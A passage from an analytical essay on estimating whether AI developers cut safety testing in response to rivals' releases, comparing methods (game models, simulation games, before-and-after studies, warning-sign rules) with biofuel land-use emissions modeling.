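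Better coordination did not remove the disagreement. According to EPA's *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling*, the agency ran the same scenarios through five models and published the results in 2023. The results still differed substantially, and one model estimated slightly negative land-use emissions from corn ethanol.

Part of the disagreement is about how much more farmers can grow on existing fields. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that higher prices would not increase average yields, while later studies with GTAP assumed that a 10 percent rise in prices would raise yields by 2.5 percent. The evidence is too weak to establish a precise value. A model of AI developers would need a similar figure, such as the number of weeks of testing a developer drops for each month it falls behind. The public record of past releases contains far too little information to estimate one.

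Researchers also expect lower estimates from models that include more ways for markets to adjust. In AI, B might respond to A's release by lowering its prices or advertising more, so a model in which B can only cut its testing could exaggerate the danger.

Joiner and colleagues find broad agreement that indirect land-use change happens and on how. The main dispute is about its size. For AI developers, even the direction of a rival's response is uncertain, because the rival may slow down rather than speed up.

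### Game models

The builder of a game model can calculate both courses of events exactly, because the builder decides what B wants and what it can do. Such models help identify the conditions under which B would hurry, but they can't show that real managers behave like the firms in the model.

The models also differ in how strongly developers respond. At one extreme, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts its safety sharply. At the other, the rivals in Gan's main example ignore a very small act of restraint. Researchers could learn more from these differences by following EPA's approach and running several models with the same release and starting positions.

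A single model can also give more than one answer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, racing and pacing are both equilibria in some cases. Fudenberg and Koh partly address this by calculating limits on the probability of disaster that apply to every equilibrium in a broad class. A risk account could likewise report a range rather than the result of a single equilibrium.

### Strategic simulations

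In simulations, people make the decisions. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and AI companies racing to develop very advanced AI. Each turn, teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams playing companies often emphasised safety to governments but neglected it internally. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. The players knew of the risks, since in at least 25 of the games more than half worked in AI development or governance or were training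 to do so.

But these games do not measure how much rivals change a company's behavior, because there was no comparison group of companies without rivals. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Players had no real company at stake, and the game's rules encouraged them to compete. Real companies have been more willing to wait, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed.

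Simulations are better at revealing responses that an analyst had not considered. In them, teams frequently stole one another's AI models or research secrets, and states that were behind sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from deploying its AI. A model in which B can only change its testing schedule would leave out both.

Organisers could turn the game into an experiment by starting every group from the same position and deciding at random whether A releases its model. Suppose B cuts its testing in 12 of 20 games with a release and in 5 of 20 without one. The estimated effect is 35 percentage points, but with so few games, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 64. A more precise estimate would need more games, and the facilitators ran only slightly more than 40 in four years. Players may also behave differently from managers.

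### Before-and-after studies

A before-and-after study would examine real decisions. Suppose B planned six weeks of testing, but did only four after A's release. Over the same period, B cut half a week from its tests of another product that doesn't compete with A's, because its testing tools had improved. If the better tools saved the same amount of time on both products, A's release accounts for the remaining week and a half of the two-week cut. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

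It fails if the tools helped one product more than the other, or if B had already hurried because of a rumour. An unaffected product to compare against may also be hard to find, because the few frontier developers all watch one another and a rushed project can take staff from other projects at the same company. The result is also measured in weeks, and to convert it into a change in risk, we would need to know what the missing tests could have found.

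Biofuels again offer some encouragement. Joiner and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues that used data from 2002 to 2018. It attributed about a fifth of the conversion of forest to oil palm in Indonesia and Malaysia to the extra demand for vegetable oil from biofuels. But researchers can observe far more changes in land use than major AI releases, so a similar study of AI developers would probably be much less certain.

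### How publishing an account could change conduct

Publishing a risk account may change the behavior it describes. If A sees that its release would add 2 percentage points to the total risk, it may delay the release. B would then keep its tests, and the total risk would be 1 percent. A forecast of 3 percent would look wrong, even if it was right about what would have happened without publication.

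Publication could also encourage developers to take more risk. Suppose a government caps total risk at 4 percent and the published total is 3 percent. A and B may each decide they can safely use the remaining point. If both do, the total reaches 5 percent. The government could prevent this by assigning the spare point to one developer or to nobody.

Companies would also have reasons to influence the figures. Under a ledger by cause, B's entry falls from 2 points to 1 if B convinces the regulator that A's release made it hurry. B's managers might therefore blame A in their minutes, which would make the minutes less useful as evidence. A would have a reason to argue that B had planned to cut its testing all along.

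*Lessons Learned from 18 Years of Arguing About Indirect Land Use Change* (Martin, 2025) describes how biofuel producers responded when California began adding estimates of land-use emissions to each fuel's score. The state assigned 71.4 grams per megajoule to palm oil, 29.1 to soybean oil and none to used cooking oil, so producers searched the world for ingredients with low scores. Yet Chen and colleagues found that the choice between vegetable oils makes little difference to deforestation, because food companies that lose one oil buy another. Producers also lobbied for lower federal estimates, and in 2025 Congress excluded indirect land-use change from the calculation of a fuel tax credit.

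Martin argues that California's scores don't measure any well-defined quantity because they combine attributional and consequential estimates. He would use attributional scores to guide individual producers and consequential analysis to design direct limits, for example on how much vegetable oil can go into fuel.

An AI regulator could similarly hold each developer responsible for its own testing under a ledger by origin, and use estimates of race responses to decide whether the industry needs a common rule. A six-week minimum testing period would stop B from cutting two weeks from its testing, whether or not A prompted the cut.

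### Who could hold the records

Test results and planned release dates are valuable secrets. Exchanging them could breach competition law and make the race between developers fiercer, so someone other than the developers would have to collect the records.

The outside auditors required by the White House Accord are one possibility. But an auditor who sees only B's records can't compare them with A's, so the auditors would need to send their findings to a single office in a common format. A government agency with legal powers could collect the records directly, without depending on the companies' goodwill. Gruetzemacher and colleagues support compulsory transparency, even if only officials see the information, and want governments to have enough technical staff to form their own views. But an agency might play down the risk if its government wanted to stay ahead of another country.

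An office that knew every developer's internal capabilities would also be an obvious target for spies. It could reduce the danger by collecting only what it needs. To detect a shortened test, it needs dates, a list of planned and completed tests, and a rough capability level. It does not need the model itself or details of how to get around the model's safeguards.

Developers could also deposit their plans in encrypted form before testing begins and give the office the key only after the release. Until then, nobody outside the company could read the plan, and the company could not rewrite it.

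### Warning signs and precise probabilities

Even with good records, an estimate of B's response may be very uncertain. Suppose the chance that A's release causes B to cut its testing is between 20 and 80 percent, and the cut would raise B's risk by between 0.2 and 2 percentage points. The expected increase is then between 0.04 and 1.6 points, a 40-fold range. Publishing a single figure from the middle of that range would make the estimate look much more precise than it is.

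European lawmakers faced a similar problem with biofuels. They concluded, according to Joiner and colleagues, that estimates of indirect land-use change were too uncertain to include in each fuel's score. Instead, they capped fuels made from food and feed crops at 7 percent of transport energy, with lower caps in some countries.

A regulator could also act on a warning sign without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For example, it could flag any developer that drops at least a third of its planned tests within a month of a rival's release. Some flags would be wrong, because developers also drop tests for other reasons. Suppose 10 of 100 releases are rushed in response to a rival, and the rule flags 8 of these and 14 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 22 flags, or 36 percent, are then correct. That is too unreliable to justify a fine for racing, but it is enough reason to ask the developer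 why it dropped the tests and whether it can complete them before a wider release.

A stricter rule might flag only developers that drop half their planned tests. If it caught 5 of the 10 race responses and wrongly flagged 3 other releases, 5 of its 8 flags would be correct, but it would miss half the responses. A regulator with few investigators might prefer the stricter rule, while one more worried about missing a dangerous release would keep the broader one.
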